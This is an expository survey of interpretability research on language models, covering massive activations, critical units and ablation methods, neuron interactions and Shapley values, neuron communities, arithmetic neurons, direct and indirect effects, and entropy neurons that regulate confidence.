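Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few entries in the residual stream are far larger than the rest. In Llama 2 7B, the median entry has a magnitude of about 0.2, while the largest is over 2,600. For a short sentence, the stream has about 40,000 entries at each layer, and at most four are massive. These massive entries occur only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, always in the same two coordinates.

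These values hardly depend on the text. Across 100 passages, the largest value averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote the massive values in a single layer, just after they first appear, and let the rest of the model run as usual.

| Llama 2 7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive values set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
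| Massive values set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. The model can't function without the massive values, even though they carry almost no information about the text. In terms of the earlier comparison of ablation methods, their importance lies entirely in the average μ, not in the deviation δ(x).

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the source of these spikes in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. In Llama 2 7B, one early MLP block (layer 1, counting from zero) adds them to the stream, the layers after it leave them nearly unchanged, and one late MLP block (layer 30) cancels them by adding their negatives.

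Lu and colleagues found LLaVA's critical units in the same layers, and LLaVA's language model is a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. The count also matches, since two spike coordinates, each written once and cancelled once, make four output coordinates. If Lu and colleagues' four are coordinates 1,415 and 2,533 in each of the two layers, the ones Sun, Chen and colleagues identified, there would be little doubt that the critical units write and cancel the spikes.

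A spike starts with a small number of neurons. A Llama neuron's activation is the product of two factors, one for each of its input vectors. In the neurons that cause spikes, the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, and SiLU leaves its large input almost unchanged. The activation therefore grows with the square of the residual stream's component along that direction. These neurons' output vectors also have an unusually large entry at the spike coordinate, which makes the spike even larger.

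The first token nearly always produces a spike. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention in each layer applies the same fixed linear operation to it in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every token in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary as the first token, and 127,956 of 128,256 produced a spike. Full stops and line breaks behave similarly, because in the early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

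There are therefore several ways to remove the same spike. One can zero the neurons that produce it, as Lu and colleagues may have done with their five, or the coordinate that receives it, as Qin and colleagues may have done. A third way is to zero a single weight, the large entry that connects a neuron to the coordinate. Yu and colleagues did this in 2024 and called such entries super weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that Yu and colleagues' super weights are critical in two sizes of OLMo, an open model. But zeroing the largest weights in two other models had no effect, which suggests that a large weight matters only if it helps to produce a spike.

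Models also differ in how much they depend on a single coordinate. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in many missing tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. One of its coordinates is very large at every token position. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA-8B repeats itself endlessly when that coordinate is removed. Llama-3.1-8B loses only a little accuracy on a small set of maths problems when its largest coordinate is removed. The Llama result fits Qin and colleagues' finding that removing only some of a model's critical units usually does little harm.

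### What happens when a large coordinate disappears

A Llama model normalises the stream vector by dividing it by its root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared entry. Suppose the vector has 4,096 coordinates, one of them equal to 2,000 and the other 4,095 equal to 1. The root mean square is

√((2,000² + 4,095) / 4,096) ≈ 31.3

After the division, the large coordinate is about 64 and each of the others is about 0.03, so the large coordinate dominates the next block's input. If a researcher deletes that coordinate, the root mean square falls to about 1, and all the other coordinates stay close to 1. The next block then receives values 31 times as large as normal, which is unlike any input it has received from this token before.

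The main damage probably comes through attention. Normalisation turns spike tokens into nearly the same vector in every text, so their key vectors are nearly constant too. In many heads, the queries of other tokens match this constant key better than any other key, so the heads put most of their weight on the spike token, which becomes an attention sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that what the heads read from the sink is almost identical at every position, so it works like a constant added to the residual stream.

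A head's weights have to sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute still has to put its weight somewhere, and putting it on the sink does little harm. Without the spike, the first token's key would depend on what the first word is. Much of the weight that normally goes to the sink would then go to other tokens, and heads in nearly every layer would add information that the model had learned to leave out, which would explain how three numbers can affect the whole model.

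Qin and colleagues have some evidence for this account, although they collected it for another reason. They multiplied the activations of the critical units by various factors to check that a factor of zero did the most damage. The table shows the resulting perplexities.

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek's 70B Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
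| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |

Halving the units' activations has almost no effect, and reversing their signs does far less damage than removing them. If the units carried detailed information about the text, halving should do noticeable harm, and reversal should do at least as much damage as removal. The normalisation example gives similar results for both changes. If the large coordinate falls from 2,000 to 1,000, its normalised value changes only from 63.97 to 63.87. If it changes to −2,000, the other coordinates are still close to zero after normalisation.

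The example, with one large coordinate in one vector, is too simple to describe what happens across 80 layers. In the example, a factor of 0.3 would also change very little, but both models broke down at that factor. A factor of 5 did serious damage in Llama-3.3-70B and hardly any in the DeepSeek model.

The example helps explain why gradients miss these units. A small change to the 2,000 hardly affects the normalised vector, so the gradient is tiny. If a researcher uses that gradient to estimate the effect of setting the large coordinate to zero, its normalised value should fall by 0.07 and the others should double. In fact, it falls by 64 and the others grow 31-fold. A gradient-based ranking could easily place such a unit below thousands of ordinary ones, as may have happened with InstructBLIP.

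Ranking by noise, by contrast, favors units with large activations because it measures absolute change. A unit that drops from 2,000 to 500 scores 1,500, while one that drops from 1 to 0 scores only 1. The noise that Qin and colleagues add has a standard deviation of 5, far larger than a typical embedding entry in most of these models. It probably stops the first token from looking like a first token, so any activation spike there would change enormously. This would also explain why they find the same units whatever passage they use.

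### Do three number formats rule out outliers?

Qin and colleagues reject the idea that their critical units are just "scale outliers" that matter only because their values are so large. They repeated the ablations in three small models using 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers, and the results were almost identical. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity rose from 17.92 to 1.59 million in all three formats.

This rules out rounding error and overflow, which would have changed with the format, but it doesn't show that the units' values are of ordinary size. In any format, a coordinate of 2,000 among coordinates of 1 is an outlier, and deleting it enlarges the others 31-fold. Printing the activations would show whether there are outliers.

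They also report that ablation left the "RMSNorm values" unchanged, with an average difference of exactly zero across layers. If these values are the sizes of vectors after normalisation, the result is uninformative, because normalisation gives every vector the same size. If they are the sizes before normalisation, a difference of exactly zero is hard to believe when the ablation changed the model's predictions so much.

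In another test, they removed normalisation from Llama-3.2-1B at one position at a time, and the ablated model's perplexity was still between 67,000 and 3.8 million. But the model kept its normalisation everywhere else. They also don't report the perplexity with normalisation removed and the critical units intact, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from the ablation.

Two simple experiments would be more informative. The first is mean ablation, with a separate mean for the first token. If the units only supply constants, the model should still work normally, as Llama 2 7B did in Sun, Chen and colleagues' experiment. The second is to zero the units everywhere except at the first position, which Liu and colleagues and Li and Janson already exclude from their ablations. This should do little harm in a model whose spikes occur only at the first token.

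### Critical units that are not constants

Ji and colleagues looked for units that were among the most active in their part of the model on each of four prompts, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, code and other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing the 90 top-ranked units reduced accuracy to zero on all four kinds of task and raised perplexity on web text from 11.8 to 522. Zeroing 90 random units left perplexity at 11.8. Accuracy also fell to zero when they set the top-ranked units to their average activations (mean ablation) or to their activations at the first generated token.

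This seems to contradict the idea that critical units supply constants, but the two experiments used different averages. Ji and colleagues averaged over the tokens that the model generated, which excludes the first token of the prompt, where a Llama model's largest spikes occur. If some of the 90 units produce those spikes, setting those units to their average over later tokens would remove the spikes, as zeroing does.

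Many of Ji and colleagues' units probably do something else. Their activations are large and steady over many tokens, and in two Qwen2.5 models even moderate rescaling of such units did serious damage, whereas Qin and colleagues' units could lose half their activation with little effect. Sun, Chen and colleagues likewise distinguish massive activations from "outlier features", coordinates that are fairly large at many tokens. They found 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B version, and none was a spike coordinate. So there may be at least two kinds of small critical set, and only one is well explained.

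Ji and colleagues' results also show that benchmark scores alone can mislead about how much damage an ablation does. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing 126 units reduced accuracy to zero on all four kinds of task, but perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, a loss increase of 0.22 nats. The ablated model could still predict existing text fairly well but could no longer produce usable answers, perhaps because its small errors build up as it writes.

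Spikes don't seem to be necessary for good predictions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. The standard version had spikes of up to 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. Three versions with different normalisation had maximum values between 92 and 520 and perplexities between 9.8 and 10.0, and they still developed attention sinks. Sun, Chen and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-2 by giving each attention head its own trainable key and value, so that it no longer needed a token to serve as the sink. If spikes are the reason that three units can ruin a model, then removing any three MLP output coordinates should not ruin these models. Running Qin and colleagues' search on them would test this directly.

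## Why can each neuron be dispensable when the group is not?

Removing one or two of a model's critical units often does little harm, but removing one more then ruins the model. Qin and colleagues removed every subset of the four critical units they had found in each of two small Llama models. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing any single unit raises the loss by at most 0.031 nats, while removing all four raises it by 11.4. These units are MLP output coordinates, but groups of ordinary neurons can behave similarly.

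### Measuring interaction

Let D(S) be the rise in loss when a researcher removes the set S. The interaction is the part of that damage that the members' separate effects don't account for:

interaction(S) = D(S) − Σᵢ D(i)

In Llama-3.2-1B, removing each of the four neurons alone raises the loss by 0.031, 0.021, 0.027 and 0.011 nats, for a total of 0.09. Removing all four together raises it by 11.39 nats, so the interaction accounts for 11.30 nats, or more than 99% of the increase.

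This total can be broken down by the size of the subset that produces it. A pair's interaction term is the damage from removing both units minus their two single effects. A triple's term is the damage from removing all three minus the three single effects and the three pair terms, and so on for larger subsets. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the effect of removing a set is always the sum of its members' single effects and one such term for every subset of two or more. Qin and colleagues' perplexities for Llama-3.2-1B give these figures, in nats:

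| Units removed | Rise in loss | Terms of this size | Sum of those terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 to 0.031 | 4 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.057 to 0.094 | 6 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.24 to 0.33 | 4 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 11.39 | 1 | 10.63 |

A researcher who had tested every unit and every pair would have predicted total damage of 0.27 nats. About 93% of the actual damage comes from the four-way term, which appears only when all four units are ablated.

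In Llama-3.2-3B, removing one of its four units alone lowers perplexity from 13.47 to 13.44, so the unit looks slightly harmful when tested by itself. But removing it after the other three are gone raises perplexity from 18.6 to 386,563.

Normalisation may explain why the last removal matters so much more than the first three. Suppose a stream vector has 4,096 coordinates, four of them equal to 2,000 and the rest equal to 1. After normalisation, each ordinary coordinate is about 0.016. Deleting one, two or three of the large coordinates raises that only to 0.018, 0.023 and 0.032, because any one large coordinate is enough to keep the ordinary ones small. Deleting the fourth raises it to 1. It is a guess that Qin and colleagues' units work this way.

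Qin and colleagues conclude that they have found the minimal critical set. Their table shows that none of the four units is superfluous, but ablating some other set of two or three units might do as much damage.

### Dividing a joint effect among the members

Researchers often want one importance score per neuron, even when most of the damage belongs to the group. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is one way to share it out. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to networks that classify images. For damage, it works like this:

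φᵢ = average over all removal orders of [D(S ∪ {i}) − D(S)]

where S is the set of neurons removed before neuron i. It is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the whole effect, a neuron that never changes anything gets zero, interchangeable neurons get equal shares, and the shares for a sum of two performance measures are the sums of the shares for each.

For the four units in Llama-3.2-1B, the shares are 2.87, 2.85, 2.85 and 2.82 nats. They add up to the damage from removing all four, but no single removal does about 2.85 nats of damage. Removing a unit does at most 0.25 nats of damage if at least one other critical unit remains, and about 11.1 if it is the last to go. Four units that didn't interact and each did 2.85 nats of damage when removed would have the same average share, but losing any one of them would be a serious problem.

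Computing exact Shapley values also requires testing every subset, which takes 16 tests for four units but over 268 million for 28. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sampled random orders to estimate the values of 17,216 filters (groups of units that share weights) in the image classifier Inception-v3. Removing the 20 filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 8%, while removing 20 random ones did not change it. Shapley values can therefore identify a group whose removal does damage, but an engineer can't use them to determine which single neuron is safe to delete.

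### Backups, bottlenecks and surplus votes

Different arrangements produce different interactions. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe them as logic gates, in which several components feed a later one. In an OR gate, any one input is enough, so removing one of two does nothing and removing both does all the damage. The interaction is positive. In an AND gate, the later component needs every input, so removing either one does all the damage and removing both does no more. The interaction is negative. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own amount and the interaction is zero. (The sign depends on the convention. In *Hedonic Neurons* (2025), which measures pairwise interactions between MLP neurons, negative values mean redundancy and positive ones mean cooperation.)

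A positive interaction can come from the way damage is measured, so it doesn't prove that the model contains an OR gate. Suppose the correct token's logit is 8 higher than its only rival's, and four neurons each contribute 2 to that lead. Removing one, two, three or four of them raises the loss by 0.002, 0.018, 0.127 or 0.693 nats, respectively. The joint damage is about 80 times the sum of the single effects, even though the neurons' contributions to the logits are additive. Each neuron looks dispensable because the correct token still leads by 6 without it, and the loss is already close to zero at that lead.

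Surplus votes can't plausibly explain the results for Llama-3.2-1B. Removing the last unit raises the loss by about 11 nats. If each removal had shifted the logits by a similar amount, the first three would have shifted them by about 33 in total while raising the loss by only 0.33 nats. That would require very large logit margins, but the model's normal loss is 2.9 nats per token, so it is often quite unsure.

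### Finding groups without choosing a task first

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses ten million prompts to look for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly matter together. Most researchers instead start with a task, such as addition, and look for the neurons involved in it.

1. For each prompt, they score every neuron at the final token position by the size of its activation times the gradient of the log probability of the model's top prediction. They keep the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers.
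2. They count how often each pair of neurons appears among the top five on the same prompt. Neurons that appear often will also coincide often by chance, so they keep only pairs that coincide far more than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. An algorithm divides the resulting network of neurons into tightly connected groups. They run it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and keep groups of up to 128 neurons.
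4. They test the groups on another ten million prompts.

They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which rank among the top five in their layer on more than 20% of prompts.

The tests all use zero ablation at the final position and measure the KL divergence from the intact model's prediction p. A group passes on a prompt, for a given set of layers, if it meets three conditions:

necessity: KL(p ‖ group removed) ≥ 0.7

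layer necessity: KL(p ‖ all MLP neurons in these layers removed) ≥ 0.7

sufficiency: KL(p ‖ only the group kept in these layers) ≤ 0.2

The second and third tests leave the always-on neurons in those layers in place. Requiring layer necessity excludes prompts for which the model doesn't need those layers, since any group would be "sufficient" there. The sufficiency threshold is fairly lenient, since by Pinsker's inequality a KL of 0.2 allows up to 32 percentage points of probability to move.

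### Six neurons after "an"

One group of six neurons, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model predicts "essential" with probability 0.75, but without the group its top prediction is "crucial".

To check that the group does this in general, Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in the article "an", whether or not the group had passed its tests on them.

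| In the six layers | Median KL (nats) | Mean change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Six neurons removed | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All removed except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All removed except the six and four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

At this position, ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers provide nearly everything required from those layers to make the prediction. The six neurons matter less in set phrases such as "to give you an example", where the model can predict the last word without them.

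Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. This control is weak because random neurons are probably less active on these prompts than the selected ones, but the sufficiency result doesn't depend on this control.

Removing the six neurons does more damage than removing nearly everything in their layers. The remaining neurons probably keep promoting words that suit the topic, such as "crucial", and nothing now suppresses those that start with a consonant. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found something similar with attention heads in GPT-2 Small, on prompts like the one about Mary and John. Ablating all 144 heads reduced the model's preference for the correct name less than ablating only the 26 heads of the known circuit. Removing a larger set can therefore do less damage than removing a smaller one.

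### Do the six neurons back each other up?

Shilov and colleagues next tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group had passed its tests. They had already removed the other MLP neurons in the six layers, except the always-on ones, so the removed neurons couldn't make up for a missing member of the group.

With all six neurons in place, the mean KL is 0.06. Removing any one of them leaves it between 0.06 and 0.07. This is true even of the strongest, the neuron in layer 14, which lowers KL from 4.56 to 0.68 when it is the only one of the six kept.

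Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Their numbers suggest that the votes may simply add up. Suppose the intact model puts all its probability on words that start with a vowel, and a removal only moves some of that probability to other words. If q is the probability left on the vowel-initial words, KL is −ln q, and each KL gives a value of q:

| Neurons kept (by layer) | Mean KL | Implied q |
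|---|---|---|
| none | 4.56 | 1% |
| 2, 8, 13 | 2.20 | 11% |
| 14 | 0.68 | 51% |
| 2, 8, 12, 13 | 0.65 | 52% |
| 5, 12 | about 0.2 | 82% |
| 5, 14 | 0.07 | 93% |
| all six | 0.06 | 94% |

The layer-14 neuron raises the log odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), by about 4.6, the layer-12 neuron by about 2.2 and the layer-5 neuron by about 3.9. If these contributions add, q should reach 98% with only the neurons in layers 5 and 14, and also with all six except the layer-14 neuron. The measured KL in both cases is within 0.01 of its value with all six neurons, so restoring the missing neurons would repair hardly any more damage. The remaining 0.06 presumably comes from the loss of the other neurons in those layers.

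This check is rough, because an average KL over 100 prompts doesn't convert exactly into a probability. Measuring the log odds directly would be better. But the check shows that neurons can look redundant without any of them switching on to replace a lost one. The group's combined effect may just be larger than the prediction requires.

In some groups, removing a single neuron has a large effect. One such group has seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 and helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe". Removing one of its neurons in layer 23 raises the mean KL from 0.05 to 7.37. The other neurons could depend on that neuron, or it could produce nearly all of the group's effect by itself. Keeping that neuron and removing the other six would distinguish between the two explanations, because the prediction would be preserved only if the neuron produced the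 effect by itself.

### How much of the model's behaviour do such groups explain?

For 10.3% of the test prompts, Shilov and colleagues found a group that passes all three tests in at least one layer. The share falls to 8.7% if a single group has to pass across at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% for at least twelve layers. With groups limited to 16 neurons, the share for at least one layer is 6.7%.

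Many groups could pass by luck, because the method tries thousands of candidates on many combinations of layers. To measure this, the researchers shuffled neurons between groups, keeping each neuron in its layer and each group the same size. In a smaller run based on one million prompts, the shuffled groups covered 2.9% of prompts and the real groups covered 9.9%. Lucky passes are therefore fairly common, but they account for well under half of the coverage.

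In the same run, groups built by scoring neurons on activation size alone covered only 2.5–2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups, and groups built from gradients alone covered 6.3%. Activation size by itself is apparently a poor predictor of which neurons work together.

The groups often have quite narrow functions. A language model labelled 5,281 of them, assigning 42.3% to common phrases, such as "each other", and 19.5% to suppression of a particular token. Grammar accounted for only 2.9% of the groups but 15.3% of the prompts they covered. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may be wrong or too broad.

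"Sufficient" also has a limited meaning here, because all attention heads and the MLP blocks in other layers keep working. The ablated neurons also keep working at every position except the last, and attention can still bring their results forward. The test would miss a group whose members act at different positions, which could easily happen in arithmetic if some neurons read the numbers and others add them.

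The always-on neurons make the sufficiency test easier to pass, since they may supply steady values that the later layers need. Zero ablation makes it harder to pass, because setting tens of thousands of neurons to zero could disrupt the later layers even if none of those neurons carried useful information. The same disruption would make the two necessity tests easier to pass. Repeating all three tests with mean ablation would show how much the results depend on using zeros.

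Failing to find a group is weak evidence that none exists. The search results depend on the prompts, and at each setting the algorithm puts a neuron in only one group, although the neuron may take part in several computations.

### Addition and verb agreement

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used a different method to find a small set of neurons in a model from the same family. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, they studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They first located the directions in the residual stream that carry the answer after layer 18. Then they picked the 28 neurons in that layer, 0.2% of the total, whose output vectors overlap unusually strongly with those directions.

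| Task | Intact accuracy | 28 neurons removed | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition up to 100 + 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

The neurons are close to sufficient within their layer, but they are only partly necessary. Accuracy without them stays far above chance, so other neurons must also contribute to the sum. Keeping only the 28 neurons causes errors mainly when both numbers are large. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their cutoff, which they chose by eye, left out some neurons needed for large sums.

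These neurons fall into clusters whose activity repeats as the sum increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A period-2 neuron distinguishes odd sums from even ones, while a period-10 neuron responds to the last digit. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed just the two period-2 neurons, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. But the last digit also determines whether a sum is odd or even, so the other clusters still carry much of the same information. Neurons with different functions can therefore partly compensate for each other's removal.

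Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They measured the gap between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms, using mean ablation, and computed two scores for a set C:

faithfulness = (gap with only C kept − gap with nothing kept) / (intact gap − gap with nothing kept)

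completeness = (gap with C removed − gap with nothing kept) / (intact gap − gap with nothing kept)

A perfect set C has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The completeness score tests for backups outside C, because with a backup the gap would remain after C is removed.

Arora and colleagues, who count a neuron separately at each token position, found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect scores on both. When they used MLP output coordinates instead of neurons, they needed sets roughly 100 times as large. They tested each of four sentence patterns on only 40 pairs of simple template sentences, so the set may be larger for ordinary text.

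Arora and colleagues also found a neuron that is hard to replace. On 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

### What one-at-a-time rankings miss

When either of two neurons can do a job alone, ablating each one separately gives both a low score. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that philosophers have long called this problem overdetermination, and that testing one component at a time will systematically miss such causes.

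*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a dormant backup can have exactly the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing. When it does, no score computed from those three numbers can tell the two apart.

Searching step by step helps only a little. A researcher who goes through the neurons one by one, deleting each one the model doesn't need, will delete the first of two backups because the second is still there. The second will then look essential. According to Chen and colleagues, such greedy searches recover only part of an OR gate, and gradient estimates recover none of it.

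Researchers can look for backups by removing some components first and then measuring the others again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* scores each component by how much its effect grows after a chosen set is removed. It tests the method on GPT-2 Small, where earlier researchers had identified three attention heads that supply the right name and eight backups for them. The score ranks a known backup above another head chosen at random 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. But the researcher has to know which heads to remove first. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to about 40%, slightly worse than guessing.

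Surplus votes are easier to find than dormant backups because they still have a small effect on the logits. Shilov and colleagues' method can detect them, since a neuron only has to rank in the top five of its layer, however small its score. The method would miss a perfect backup with a gradient of zero.

Some evidence suggests that simple rankings are often good enough. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) removed pairs of high-ranking MLP neurons from two models, 184 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B. The interactions were noisy and showed no consistent correction, so adding the single effects was a reasonable first approximation. However, the test covered only neurons that already ranked highly, which would exclude good backups. It also covered only pairs, and pair terms can be a small part of the total. For Qin and colleagues' four units in Llama-3.2-1B, they come to 0.18 nats out of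 11.39.

A necessary group can include neurons that are not themselves necessary. If a neuron that does nothing were added to the six that favour vowels after "an", the seven would pass the same tests of necessity and sufficiency. Only removing members from the group, alone and in combination, can show which of them contribute. Such a test may already have revealed a weak member among the six. Four of the five pairs that include the layer-14 neuron bring the mean KL below 0.5, but the fifth does not, because its other neuron adds too little.

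## By what routes does a removal reach the output?

Ablating a neuron changes the residual stream, which can affect the prediction by several routes. The unembedding maps the stream to logits, so the logits change directly. The final normalisation divides the stream by its size, so removing a large vector rescales every logit. Later attention and MLP blocks take the altered stream as input, and their outputs can add to the effect or cancel part of it. A neuron can therefore have a large effect by one route but little effect overall.

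### Total, direct and indirect effects

The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output when every later layer recomputes from the altered stream. Most of the ablations described so far measure this. The direct effect is the change when only the neuron's own term differs and every later block keeps its output from the intact run. The indirect effect is the change when the neuron's own term stays as it was and the later blocks take the outputs they would have after the ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) set out these definitions for language models in *The Hydra Effect*, borrowing them from causal inference.

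To measure all three, a researcher can proceed as follows.

1. Run the intact model and store every block's output and the scale factor of the final normalisation.
2. Ablate the neuron and let the later blocks recompute. The change in the output is the total effect.
3. Go back to the stored run, alter only the neuron's term in the final stream, and compute the logits again. This gives the direct effect.
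4. Combine the neuron's original term with the later blocks' outputs from step 2. This gives the indirect effect.

The final stream is a sum, so the change in any logit splits exactly into parts:

change in logit = change in the neuron's own term + change in later blocks' terms + change from rescaling

The first two parts use the original scale factor. Loss and KL divergence don't split so neatly, because softmax isn't linear.

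Suppose a neuron adds 2.0 to the correct token's logit, and a neuron in a later layer responds by subtracting 1.5. Zeroing the earlier neuron removes the 2.0 but also stops the later neuron from subtracting 1.5, so the logit falls by only 0.5 if the scale factor stays the same. The direct effect is four times the total effect, so someone who saw only the total would underestimate how much the earlier neuron contributes to the intact model's prediction.

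### Straight to the logits

Leaving aside the normalisation's fixed weights, the direct change in the logit of token t is

(r − a) × (w · uₜ) / s

where a is the neuron's activation, r the replacement value, w its output vector, uₜ the unembedding's vector for the token, and s the scale factor. Researchers call this kind of calculation direct logit attribution. It needs no extra run of the model. It applies only at the neuron's own token position, because only attention can carry its output to later ones.

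The formula keeps s fixed, but removing anything from the stream also changes s. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the resulting error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. They removed each head's output from the final stream and recomputed s. On average, the formula was off by 49% of the size of the recomputed effect.

Some researchers count the rescaling as part of the direct effect, while others freeze the scale and leave it out. For some neurons, this choice determines nearly all of the measured direct effect.

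### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2's last layer that have large weights but very little influence on any particular logit. They called these entropy neurons because the neurons seemed to change the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how the neurons do this.

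They first looked for last-layer neurons whose output vectors have nearly the same dot product with every token's unembedding vector, after correcting for the vectors' lengths. Such a neuron adds about the same amount to every logit, which barely changes the softmax probabilities. They picked six of these neurons in GPT-2 Small that also had large weights.

Stolfo and colleagues then split the 768-dimensional residual stream into perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the unembedding matrix responds to each. The response drops almost to zero at around the 755th direction. They call the remaining dozen or so directions the matrix's effective null space, and the outputs of all six neurons lie almost entirely within it.

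A vector in the null space still makes the stream longer. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 4 and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 3. The total length is then √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the normalisation divides by 5 instead of 4, which multiplies every logit by 0.8.

An ablation could cause exactly this if it used an activation from another text and so switched the neuron on at a token where it is normally silent. With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the result would be:

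| Token | Probability before | Probability after | Change in loss if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (logit 2, then 1.6) | 0.665 | 0.606 | +0.094 |
| B (logit 1, then 0.8) | 0.245 | 0.272 | −0.106 |
| C (logit 0, then 0) | 0.090 | 0.122 | −0.306 |

A's probability falls and the KL divergence is 0.009 nats, but A is still the top token because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number cannot change their order.

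With a realistic vocabulary, the KL can be much larger. Suppose one token has a logit of 12 and 50,000 others have a logit of 0. Scaling all the logits by 0.8 cuts the top token's probability from 76% to 23%, and the KL is 0.65 nats. Always choosing the most likely token would still give the same result, but sampling would usually give a different one.

Zeroing an entropy neuron where it is active does the opposite. In the example, it multiplies every logit by 1.25 and makes the model more confident.

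### How much of the effect goes through normalisation?

To isolate this route, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated each neuron and measured the average absolute change in loss. They then repeated the ablation with the normalisation's denominator held at its intact value. In the last layer no later blocks can respond, so the difference between the two measurements comes from rescaling. They report it as

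share through normalisation = 1 − (effect with the denominator frozen / total effect)

On 25,600 tokens of web text, freezing the denominator greatly reduced the effect of removing the six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. It eliminated about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. In Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and Gemma 2B, it eliminated only 30–40%, so most of the effect in those three models doesn't depend on the scale. The samples for the larger models were small, with only 7,680 tokens for LLaMA2 7B.

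Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout during training encourages a null space in the unembedding. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, and the unembedding of the version trained with dropout responded less to its weakest directions. This comparison of a single pair of models doesn't show that entropy neurons need dropout.

One neuron in GPT-2 Small seems to limit the loss from confident mistakes. Stolfo and colleagues reduced its activation to the mean wherever it was higher. The loss fell slightly where the model's top prediction was right, but rose sharply where the model was confidently wrong. In one text, the model gave a high probability to "Mes" continuing as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss when it didn't.

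The neuron is especially active when a text repeats itself. Stolfo and colleagues tested 100-token passages, each followed by a copy of itself, and found that reducing the neuron's activation lowered entropy on the copy by up to 70%. For repeated six-token phrases in ordinary web text, the reduction was at most 20%. This smaller figure is probably a better guide to the neuron's importance in normal use.

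### Entropy neurons since 2024

Baroni and colleagues tested the mechanism by replacing each normalisation step in GPT-2 with division by a constant, one step at a time, and retraining the model briefly after each change. Mean-ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation. Retraining with normalisation left in place also weakened the neurons considerably, so the retraining may account for some of their loss of function. Still, a null-space neuron cannot affect the logits when the divisor is constant.

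The new GPT-2 Medium was overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, although other changes to the model may have contributed. Its loss on web text was only 0.025 nats higher than that of the retrained model with normalisation. Entropy neurons therefore matter to the original model, but after some retraining a model can do without them with little increase in loss.

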